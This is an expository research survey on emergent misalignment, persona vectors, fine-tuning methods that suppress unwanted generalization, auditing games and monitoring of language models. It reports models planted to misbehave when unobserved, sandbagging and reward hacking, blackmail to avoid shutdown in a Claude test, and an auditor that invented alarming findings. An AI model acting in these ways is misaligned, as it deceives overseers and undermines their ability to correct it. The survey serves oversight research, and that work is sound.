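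Five models were trained to misbehave, for example by leaving out obvious risks, only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten standard attacks could not distinguish these models from well-behaved controls, but updating 5% of the weights distinguished them for all five behaviours. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on, using examples related to the planted behaviours but not the same.

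The results on a behaviour that nobody had planted are more informative. A large automated search had found prompts that made the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B pretend to have run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues updated 5% of the weights, the model reached 64% of its fully trained score for pretending to run code and 0% for the other two behaviours. The behaviour that the model learned most easily was therefore the one it had already shown in response to real prompts.

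This method needs examples of the behaviour, so it cannot discover one that nobody suspects, but it could check what an unsupervised search finds. An auditor could train the original model on the steered model's answers and see whether it learns them more easily than comparable behaviours. Nobody seems to have tried this, and Kane and colleagues have not yet measured how often their method raises false alarms or misses a real behaviour.

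## Directions along which fine-tuned language models generalize

Kane and colleagues' test relied on models learning some behaviours more easily than others. This tendency can cause trouble in ordinary fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. When all the examples come from one narrow task, the model can learn just that task or something broader that also fits the examples. This is the best-studied case of language models generalizing from one training set in two ways.

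### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the security flaws. Afterwards the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the reported rate as about 20% of answers for GPT-4o, about 50% for the later GPT-4.1, and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Other researchers produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations for extreme sports.

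The narrow solution here is "write insecure code when asked for code", and the broad one is "be harmful". The broad solution may be several different ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 data sets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had increased. The paper also cites an earlier OpenAI study in which training on insecure code led mostly to seeking control and violating privacy, while training on incorrect advice led to directly harmful recommendations.

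A model can also learn something between the two. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. With only 20% insecure code, an instruction to format the answer as a Python string raised the rate to 22.3%.

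Common remedies had the same weakness. Models trained on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code were still misaligned when a prompt contained code-related cues. Inoculation prompting adds a statement to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable. After this training, similar statements triggered misalignment, even some with the opposite meaning. A low score on the standard questions is therefore weak evidence that a method has removed the broad solution.

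### A direction shared between models

In 2025, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues looked for the broad solution in the activations. They computed a direction for each fine-tuned model by subtracting its average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned ones. The directions from models trained on different kinds of bad advice had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Removing one model's direction from another model also made the second model less misaligned.

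Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether the models also use the same parts to produce this direction. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model on medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, by how far each pushed the original model's activations toward the direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models, whereas unrelated rankings would have about 0.001 such heads on average.

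Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model reduced misalignment:

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers (%) | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports advice | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, so the exact rates are uncertain. The gap between chosen and random heads is convincingly large for financial and sports advice, but less so for medical advice.

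However, all three data sets consist of advice, and the shared direction may depend on that. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on advice with models trained on code. They also rewrote some of the data in the other format while keeping the content. For example, one data set expresses unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, and they turned each answer into a small program that returns the same sentence.

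| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

Removing the wrong direction can make a model give more misaligned answers. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the direction found in that model lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

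Drake and Eberstadt took a misalignment direction from one Qwen model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining with the first. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. So models seem to reuse related directions even beyond a single family of fine-tuned models, but nobody has found a single direction that accounts for emergent misalignment across all training sets.

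### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

A model can learn the narrow solution if training forces it to. Soligo, Turner and colleagues did this by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers outside the training topic. They then compared the narrow and broad solutions on efficiency, which is how low the training loss gets for a given size of change to the model, and stability, which is how little the loss rises after a perturbation to that change. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) summarize the result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* as showing that the broad solution is much easier to reach on these measures.

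A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose fine-tuning can adjust two numbers, g and d. Increasing g makes all answers more harmful, while increasing d makes only medical answers more harmful, and by a smaller amount. Medical answers have harmfulness g + 0.25d, all other answers have harmfulness g, and the training loss on bad medical advice is (1 − g − 0.25d)².

| | Broad solution | Narrow solution |
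|---|---|---|
| Change (g, d) | (1, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Size of the change | 1 | 4 |
| Harmfulness of other answers | 1 | 0 |
| Loss if the size may not exceed 1 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Loss after raising g by 10% of the size | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, but the narrow one needs a change four times as large and is less stable when the perturbation is proportional to the change. Gradient descent from (0, 0) moves four times as far along g as along d, because the loss is four times as sensitive to g. It ends close to the broad solution, at about (0.94, 0.24), where the medical data provide no gradient to move it away.

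In this example, the narrow solution is less stable only because it changes the weights more, so a perturbation of 10% of that change is a larger step. Curvature plays no part, since the Hessian is the same everywhere, but in a real network the two solutions may differ in curvature as well. If the perturbation had a fixed length ε instead, stability would measure curvature directly, because a random step from a minimum raises the loss by about ½ε² times the average Hessian eigenvalue. Efficiency, by contrast, depends on how far the weights have to move from where fine-tuning starts, which can't be determined from the Hessian at the end of training.

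Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a better solution without a penalty by varying how the learning rate changes during training. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice and looked for pairs of runs in which the run with lower training loss was also better aligned. On test sets of at least 200 questions, the largest alignment advantage in such a pair was about four points out of 100. This is consistent with training strongly favouring the broad solution, though the result covers only one model and one data set.

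The fine-tuning method can affect how a model generalizes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction, built from a limited number of directions, to each weight matrix. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned with LoRA but only 0.3% when they updated all the weights. They suggest that full fine-tuning has enough capacity to teach the model to write insecure code without making it broadly misaligned, while LoRA produces broad misalignment as a simpler solution. But training on bad medical advice led to about 19% misaligned answers even with full fine-tuning, so extra capacity does not always prevent broad misalignment.

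Part of the effect may be a loss of earlier safety training rather than a lesson in harmfulness. Zhang and colleagues found that even the most upvoted chemistry answers from an online forum made models broadly misaligned, although the most downvoted answers did so more. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain such losses by curvature. They assume that safe behaviour depends on a few steep directions of the Fisher information. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task may at first move perpendicular to these directions, but the curvature of the new task's loss can bend the path toward them. In their model, the distance moved along the steep directions then grows at least in proportion to γt², where t is the training time and γ is the strength of the bending. The damage is proportional to the square of that distance and to the curvature λ:

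damage ≥ constant × λ(γt²)² = constant × λγ²t⁴

Doubling the training time thus multiplies this minimum damage by 16 early in training. This is a reason to be cautious about any method that only checks whether fine-tuning starts in a safe direction.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is an activation direction for a character trait such as sycophancy. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, follow much the same procedure:

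1. A person names a trait and describes it in words.
2. The model answers a set of questions under instructions that encourage the trait, and again under instructions that suppress it.
3. A second language model scores each answer, and the researchers keep only coherent answers that clearly show the intended behaviour.
4. They subtract the second group's average activations from the first group's.

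To predict the effect of a training set, Chen and colleagues compare its answers with the ones the model would have given anyway:

predicted shift = average of [h(x, y) − h(x, y′)] · v / ‖v‖

Here x is a prompt, y is the answer in the training set, y′ is the model's own answer, h is the average activation over the answer, and v is the persona vector. If the training answers average 5 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own answers average 2, the difference is 3, and we should expect training to make the model more sycophantic. If the model's own answers also average 5, training on the data should change little. Chen and colleagues also reduced the shift by adding the persona vector during training, so the model no longer had to change its weights in that direction to fit the data.

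The vectors exist long before fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted them after 0.22% of the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B, and these early vectors still steered the finished chat model. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final versions, so a vector can steer the model without closely matching its final version. This fits the explanation that fine-tuning on harmful data strengthens something the model already had.

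The method is almost entirely automatic once someone has named the trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the only input is a plain-language description of the trait. But the method measures only the traits someone has named, and before 2025 few people would have thought to check a data set of insecure code for general malice toward humanity.

Tracking a list of broad traits may catch some surprises of this kind. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven named traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, while fine-tuning four models. One combination of these traits accounted for 78.6% of the variation between runs. A monitor trained on four data sets missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints from three other data sets and raised false alarms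 on 2.0% of the safe ones. It outperformed monitors built on principal components or sparse autoencoder features, so naming the traits helped in this case.

The monitor needed all seven traits because the main combination also shifted in harmless runs. Two Llama runs moved equally far along it, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The researchers also had to calibrate the monitor with measured rates of misalignment, and they expect it to need recalibration for new models and training methods.

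### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed a way in 2025 to influence which solution a model learns without changing the training data. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model normally, and compare its activations with the original model's on the same text.
2. Find candidate directions, either as the principal components of the differences or as directions from a sparse autoencoder.
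3. Have a person or a language model read text that strongly activates each candidate, and pick the directions that represent something unwanted.
4. Fine-tune the original model again with those directions switched off.
5. Switch them back on when training ends.

Switching off a direction v of length one means replacing each activation h with h − (h·v)v. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). While the direction is off, a weight change that acts only through it cannot lower the loss, so training does not favour that change. The first two steps need no labels for the unwanted behaviour, but the third requires a judgement about meaning.

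According to Drake and Eberstadt, CAFT with principal components cut emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. With sparse autoencoder directions, it reduced the Qwen model's misalignment rate only from 4.0% to 2.4%.

Drake and Eberstadt also report that steering Qwen models away from their misalignment direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made them more misaligned. Misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-weight model and from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-weight one. Steering with random directions did not raise the rate, and the result held for three training runs at each size. This does not contradict the CAFT results, because steering differs from switching a direction off. But even if adding a direction produces misalignment, pushing against it in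 training is not always safe.

### Finding the direction in the weight update

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, try to do without the step in which someone picks the unwanted directions. Their method, GRASP, begins with a normal LoRA run and takes the largest component of each matrix's weight change, uvᵀ. It then discards the fine-tuned model and trains again from the original, removing that component from the gradient g of each matrix at every step:

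g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ

Here ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of uvᵀ the gradient g contains. Unlike CAFT, this method does not change the activations. The model can still use what the direction already represented, but training cannot directly make the model rely on it more.

The method rests on the idea that an unwanted trait is the same in every example, while the task varies. Insecure code includes many kinds of flaw, each of which changes the weights in its own way, but the hidden ill intent is common to all of them. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the match between uvᵀ and the unwanted trait's direction is at least about

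1 − 2m / (s√r)

where s is the strength of the trait's average gradient, m is the strength of the task's, and r is the number of directions over which the task is spread. If the trait is ten times as strong as the task and r is 16, the match is at least 0.95. If the two are equally strong and r is 4, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

The table gives their results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on insecure code, so the task score is the share of test programs with a security flaw.

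| Method | Misaligned answers (%) | Task score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal fine-tuning | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| Gradient method with a labelled direction, two passes through the data | 3.3 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0 | 92.3 |

The labelled direction had reduced misalignment to 0.6% after one pass, but the model apparently learned the trait another way during the second. Misalignment did not return with GRASP. GRASP computes its directions only once, so the kind of drift that Springer and colleagues describe could still be a problem in longer runs. The misalignment test also used the standard questions, which would miss misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data.

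GRASP also worked on two other data sets. In a small Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment from 2.7% to 0.5%. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also trained the same model on financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it written from a right-leaning point of view. The probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with normal fine-tuning, but only to 0.397 with GRASP. The quality of the model's financial advice scored 0.99 on a five-point scale with GRASP and 0.77 with normal fine-tuning. It had scored 1.69 before any fine-tuning, so both versions had become worse at the task.

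This is the strongest evidence so far that an unsupervised method can find an unwanted generalization direction in a language model and prevent training from strengthening it. The calculation needs no labels, but it assumes that the largest component is the unwanted one. If the task is simple and the unwanted trait is subtle, the largest component could represent the task instead. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose data sets where the assumption was plausible, and they advise users to inspect the components before removing them.

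### Predicting generalization before training

GRASP and CAFT can find a direction only after a complete fine-tuning run. Li and colleagues instead try to predict from the original model where misalignment will spread. They average its activations over the training prompts and measure how far each test prompt's activations are from that average. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, prompts closer to the training data received more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness.

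The correlation makes the method look more precise than it is, because Li and colleagues first sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual prompts. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions from the original model's activations. Their predictions explained only 20–50% of the variance, but are still useful for deciding what to test.

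Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question often changed how harmful the answer was, even though the question's meaning stayed the same, and distance could not predict these changes either. Li and colleagues therefore fitted a "generalization direction", a direction in activation space along which harmfulness increases. Its correlations with the effects of added tokens and paraphrases were between 0.33 and 0.75. But fitting it requires harmfulness scores from the fine-tuned model, so it can't replace the training run.

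The distance results are also evidence against explaining emergent misalignment purely as a switch to an evil persona. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the harmfulness of answers fell with distance from the code data in all four models that Li and colleagues compared. When they simply instructed models to be evil, harmfulness had no consistent relation to that distance.

The methods differ in where they depend on someone's judgement:

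| Method | Works without labels | Needs a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Shared misalignment direction | Averaging activations | Sorting answers into aligned and misaligned |
| Persona vectors | Measuring a training set along the vector | Naming the trait and scoring answers for it |
| Trait monitor | Tracking activations during training | Naming seven traits and measuring misalignment for calibration |
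| CAFT | Computing candidate directions | Picking the unwanted ones |
| GRASP | Extracting the largest part of each weight change | Deciding that this part is unwanted |
| Distance from training data | Comparing activations in the original model | Choosing which behaviour to look for |

Distance requires the least judgement to use, but it predicts only which prompts fine-tuning will affect, not whether the answers will become harmful, sycophantic or just more like code.

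### How alignment training generalizes

Developers who train language models to behave well have the opposite problem, because they want the good behaviour to generalize as widely as possible. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Their main test puts the model in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, which had misbehaved in 22% of cases before this training, on several kinds of data.

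| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15 |
| The same, with answers that reason about values | About 30 million | 3 |
| More of the same | About 85 million | 1 |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1 |

The advice data are much less like the test, since the user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks about it. Yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data modelled on the test, and the resulting model also did best on a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included dilemmas modelled on the test, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

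The quality of the reasoning in the answers seems to have mattered most. As the last step in preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how it should behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave admirably, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of these methods work. They found the best data by trial and error, without using directions to predict the results.

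Models can generalize differently from the same examples depending on what they learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the documents differed. The starting point has a similar effect in the toy model, where training takes whichever route is already short.

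Such documents don't always have a lasting effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, models trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as those trained on documents about misaligned AI. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results. Kutasov and colleagues also caution that their methods may work less well on more capable models, although they have seen no evidence of this yet.

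## Oversight tasks that known directions could serve

Vaintrob and Rimsky suggested in 2023 that a method for tracking generalization directions could allow more powerful oversight than almost anything existing or proposed, if it worked on any network and needed no labels and little compute. They thought such methods were fairly unlikely to solve alignment alone, but that splitting large models into modules was more likely to help people check them.

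### Auditing a model before release

Ordinary tests before release can miss important behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had not covered, seen during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, then built new tests and monitoring before restoring some access.

Auditors could use a list of generalization directions to decide what to test for. For each direction, they would need a description they can understand and an input on which the direction changes the model's behavior. No blind audit seems to have used directions in the weights, so the closest evidence comes from audits that used other tools for examining a model's internals.

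Three of four teams found a hidden objective in the 2025 auditing game, but auditors did worse in a harder game later that year. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, two of which hid some of their abilities during tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly, having flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two that hid abilities. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

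Probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, gave better evidence than transcripts of the models' answers. But they also raised false alarms on harmless models, and the auditors struggled to tell when to trust them. Taylor and colleagues had only one team of auditors and a few models, so they could not estimate error rates.

*AuditBench* replaces the human auditors with a language model, so an audit can be repeated many times. Its 56 models combine 14 planted behaviours with four ways of training them in. The automated auditor can chat with a model and use one extra tool, and it succeeds if any of its ten final guesses is right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another language model to write many varied texts for the audited model to continue, and it did not read the audited model's internals.

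Tools that read or changed activations helped on only one of the four types of model. The table gives the average effect of five such tools, compared with chat alone.

| How researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confessing it | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations showing the behaviour | Weaker | About zero |
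| Documents describing the behaviour | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations showing the behaviour | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Extra information can reduce an auditor's success because the auditor spends its limited time on false leads. For example, when an honesty vector was added, models often claimed misalignment they did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. A later honesty vector did much better.

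The auditor also failed to follow up good leads. In a model that hard-codes answers to programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor still asked general questions about puzzles and coding. In a model biased against AI regulation, features for regulation and criticism of government raised the auditor's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, while two tools that did not read the model's internals reached 15 in 16. The usefulness of a list of directions would therefore depend on how well the auditor could turn each entry into a test.

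An auditor's training also affects how reliable its findings are. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an automated auditor for finding concerning behaviour, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings. They got better results when a judge compared two investigations of the same model, and they had to include harmless models in training to keep false alarms low. The resulting auditor, built on a small Claude model, matched a much larger one overall. An auditor given a long list of strange directions would have many chances to raise false alarms, so it would also need training on harmless models.

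### Choosing between classifiers that behave identically

Sometimes an overseer has to choose between two models that give the same answers on all the labeled data but different answers on some inputs they will receive in use. Sam Marks formulated this problem for classifiers in 2024. The overseer has to decide which classifier will be more accurate on the inputs where they disagree. In the strict version, she has no such inputs. In the relaxed version, she has them without labels. DivDis and ACE also require such unlabeled inputs.

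Since the classifiers give identical outputs, she has to compare how they produce them. A method must therefore find the parts of the computation that each classifier relies on and describe them well enough for her to judge whether they belong to the task.

Marks and colleagues tested this approach with a technique called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to distinguish biographies of professors from biographies of nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could use profession or gender. They then applied SHIFT:

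1. Use sparse autoencoders to split the language model's activations into features.
2. Find the features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies. There were 67.
3. Read text that activates each feature, and decide whether the feature is relevant to profession. The researchers judged that 55 of the 67 concerned gender.
4. Switch off the irrelevant features.

They measured the effect on a balanced set of biographies, with men and women in both professions, so a classifier that used only gender would get the profession right 50% of the time.

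| Classifier | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|
| Original | 62% |
| With 55 gender features switched off | 89% |
| With the features off and the last layer retrained on the original biographies | 93% |
| Trained directly on balanced biographies | 93% |

The original classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time, so it had mostly learned to predict gender instead of profession. SHIFT corrected this without any labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors. It is one of the best demonstrations so far of oversight through internal directions.

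A commenter objected that the researchers had trained the autoencoders on general text, which does include male nurses and female professors. By that argument, the experiment was closer to the relaxed version of the problem. Marks replied that the training biographies would probably have been enough, because a feature that responds to female pronouns is easy to recognise in them.

The experiment was also easy because gender is obviously the wrong clue for profession. Marks expects SHIFT to fail if one classifier identifies true statements and the other identifies statements that clever people believe. The features for "true" and "believed by clever people" might be as hard to tell apart as the classifiers. He hopes that researchers can learn more about a feature from its role in the wider computation, and that they will look for problems where the wrong features are easy to spot. One commenter's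 example of such a feature is how clever the person asking the question seems, which should not affect a classifier's answer.

### Watching training for new directions

People could also look for new directions during training, so that they can investigate an unwanted rule before the model relies on it heavily. They would need a method that takes little enough compute to run at many checkpoints and can match directions from one checkpoint to the next. Matching is difficult with Hessian eigenvectors, which can keep turning throughout training. There could also be many false alarms. A method that tracked 20 directions at each of 500 checkpoints and wrongly reported a direction as new 1% of the time would produce 100 false alarms in a single training run.

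POLCA, which uses when a model learns different skills, is the closest existing method, but it has worked only on small models. The sphere search starts from a minimum of the loss, which a network in the middle of training has not reached. Vaintrob and Rimsky proposed searching only at right angles to the gradient and ignoring directions with negative curvature, but they had not tested this.

AI companies currently rely on other methods. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal agents. It starts with probes on activations, followed by a model that reviews the agents' work, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company combines monitoring, fixed tests for known risks and adversarial audits, and acknowledges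 that each has gaps.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (earning a reward by cheating) and presents probes that detect it in real time. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

Both tools cover only problems or traits that someone has already named. A reviewing model is more flexible because it can report anything strange an agent does, but only after it happens. Directions found without labels could have an advantage when an unwanted rule still gives the same answers as the intended one, because there is no misbehaviour for a reviewing model to detect. So far this advantage is theoretical, whereas OpenAI already uses its system on its own agents.

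### Flagging unusual activity in use

Overseers of a deployed model would like to know when it gives a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the problem with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The two predictions look the same, but the model may reach them through different internal activity. Mechanistic anomaly detection records the model's activity on trusted examples and flags new cases where the activity differs, so overseers don't have to guess in advance what might go wrong.

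One common measure of the difference is the Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (h − m)ᵀS⁻¹(h − m)

Here h is the activation vector for the new case, m is the average over the trusted examples, and S is their covariance matrix, which describes how much the activations normally vary. Suppose one activation normally varies by about 1 and another by about 10. A difference of 5 from the average adds about 25 to d² for the first and about 0.25 for the second.

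In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many such detectors. They trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob. The detectors learned from easy questions with names from Alice's group, then had to tell the two kinds of prompt apart on hard questions with new names.

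The table gives the best average score for each model. The score is the probability that a detector rates a random Bob-like case as more unusual than a random Alice-like one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Data available to the detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted examples only | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Trusted examples and unlabelled new cases | 0.94 | 0.79 |

An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, and EleutherAI, the research group that ran it, reported an average score of 0.95. Johnston and colleagues suspected that the detectors were partly recognising the names, and scores on most tasks fell when they added more names.

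The results also depended on the task. On Llama, the detectors averaged between 0.89 and 0.97 for the different kinds of arithmetic but only 0.53 for judging sentiment, although the model had learned to answer in both ways. EleutherAI found that detection worked best when the average activations for the two kinds of prompt were far apart, and these averages were closer together in Llama. Detectors that used sparse autoencoder features succeeded and failed on nearly the same tasks as those that used raw activations.

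Detectors that use unlabelled new cases suit problems that people can collect examples of and reduce over time. Detectors that use only trusted examples have to catch a problem the first time it happens, which is harder. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and tests.

A detector for rare problems needs a very low false-alarm rate. If one answer in 1,000 is anomalous and the detector catches 90% of the anomalies, it can wrongly flag only about one normal answer in 1,100 if half of its alarms are to be real. Known directions might help by making alarms more specific. An alarm that a dog classifier is relying on ears would be easier to check than an alarm that a photograph is unusual.

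Overseers can also find unexpected problems without reading activations. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, uses reasoning models to look for signs of misbehaviour in users' responses. This doesn't require a list of suspected problems, but it might miss deception that users never notice.

### One number for extra hidden computation

A simpler test would check only whether a model is doing more internally than its visible behaviour requires. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) proposes a measure that might help, the local volume. This is the probability that random starting weights would fall inside a region around the trained weights where networks behave almost identically. Along each straight line out from the trained weights, the region ends where the network's outputs have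 changed by a small set amount. The probability is smaller when the behaviour requires more precisely set weights.

The ordinary volume of an N-dimensional region is proportional to the average of r(u)ᴺ, where r(u) is the distance to the boundary in direction u. This average is hard to estimate because the few directions with the most distant boundaries dominate it. With only 1,000 weights, a direction whose boundary is 1% farther away counts about 21,000 times as much. Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling flat directions more often, using statistics that the Adam training method already keeps. Since the ordinary volume can be infinite, they instead measure the probability that random starting weights fall in the region. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, they estimate this probability at 1 in 10³⁶⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰.

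Scherlis and Belrose tested the method on two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights. Both did well on the training photographs, but the researchers had trained one of them to do badly on a separate "poison" set. That network had the smaller local volume, even though they did not use the poison set to measure it. The difference also appeared when they used clean training photographs, on which the two networks' behaviour was indistinguishable. They hope such estimates can eventually help detect backdoors and other hidden behaviour.

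An auditor of a new model may not have a normal network to compare it with, as the experiment did. The comparison also has to come late enough in training, because the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of it. And a model can have a small volume simply because it has learned more, since the volume generally shrinks as training continues.

A small hidden rule might also change the estimate too little to detect. If the loss is quadratic, the region's width in each direction is inversely proportional to the square root of the curvature. A rule that raises the curvature from 0.01 to 1 along 1,000 directions makes the region ten times narrower in each of them, so the volume falls by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This changes the volume's exponent by 1,000, which is less than three millionths of the exponent for Pythia 31M. The rule might not affect the measurement at all if small weight changes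 never activate it on the sampled inputs. The local volume is therefore better suited to choosing which models to examine more closely than to showing that a model has no hidden rule.

### What every task requires

A method has to find the rules that matter, and researchers can't easily tell how many it has missed. They can measure this by planting behaviours in a model, but the result depends on how they plant them. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. Behaviours that arise by themselves could be even harder to find.

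Descriptions of directions have to be specific enough to test. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) lists questions an overseer might ask, such as whether a model has an objective it would not admit to. He wants an AI assistant that turns such a question into a testable criterion, produces data that meet it, and gives people good reason to trust the answer. If a direction is labelled "flattery", people should likewise be able to predict from the label which answers will change, and how, when they remove the direction.

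False alarms and computing requirements also limit which tasks a method can serve. A search that takes a week may be acceptable once before release, but not at every checkpoint, and monitoring every answer a deployed model gives has to take even less computation. Each false alarm then requires an investigation.

Finally, an auditor has to show that a direction drives the behaviour. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals will convince people only if it rests at least partly on behaviour. For example, evidence of malign internal reasoning would be persuasive if that reasoning also predicted what the model did. SHIFT met this standard because switching off the gender features changed the classifier's answers on the balanced biographies. An auditor of an advanced model may not be able to let the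 predicted behaviour happen as safely.

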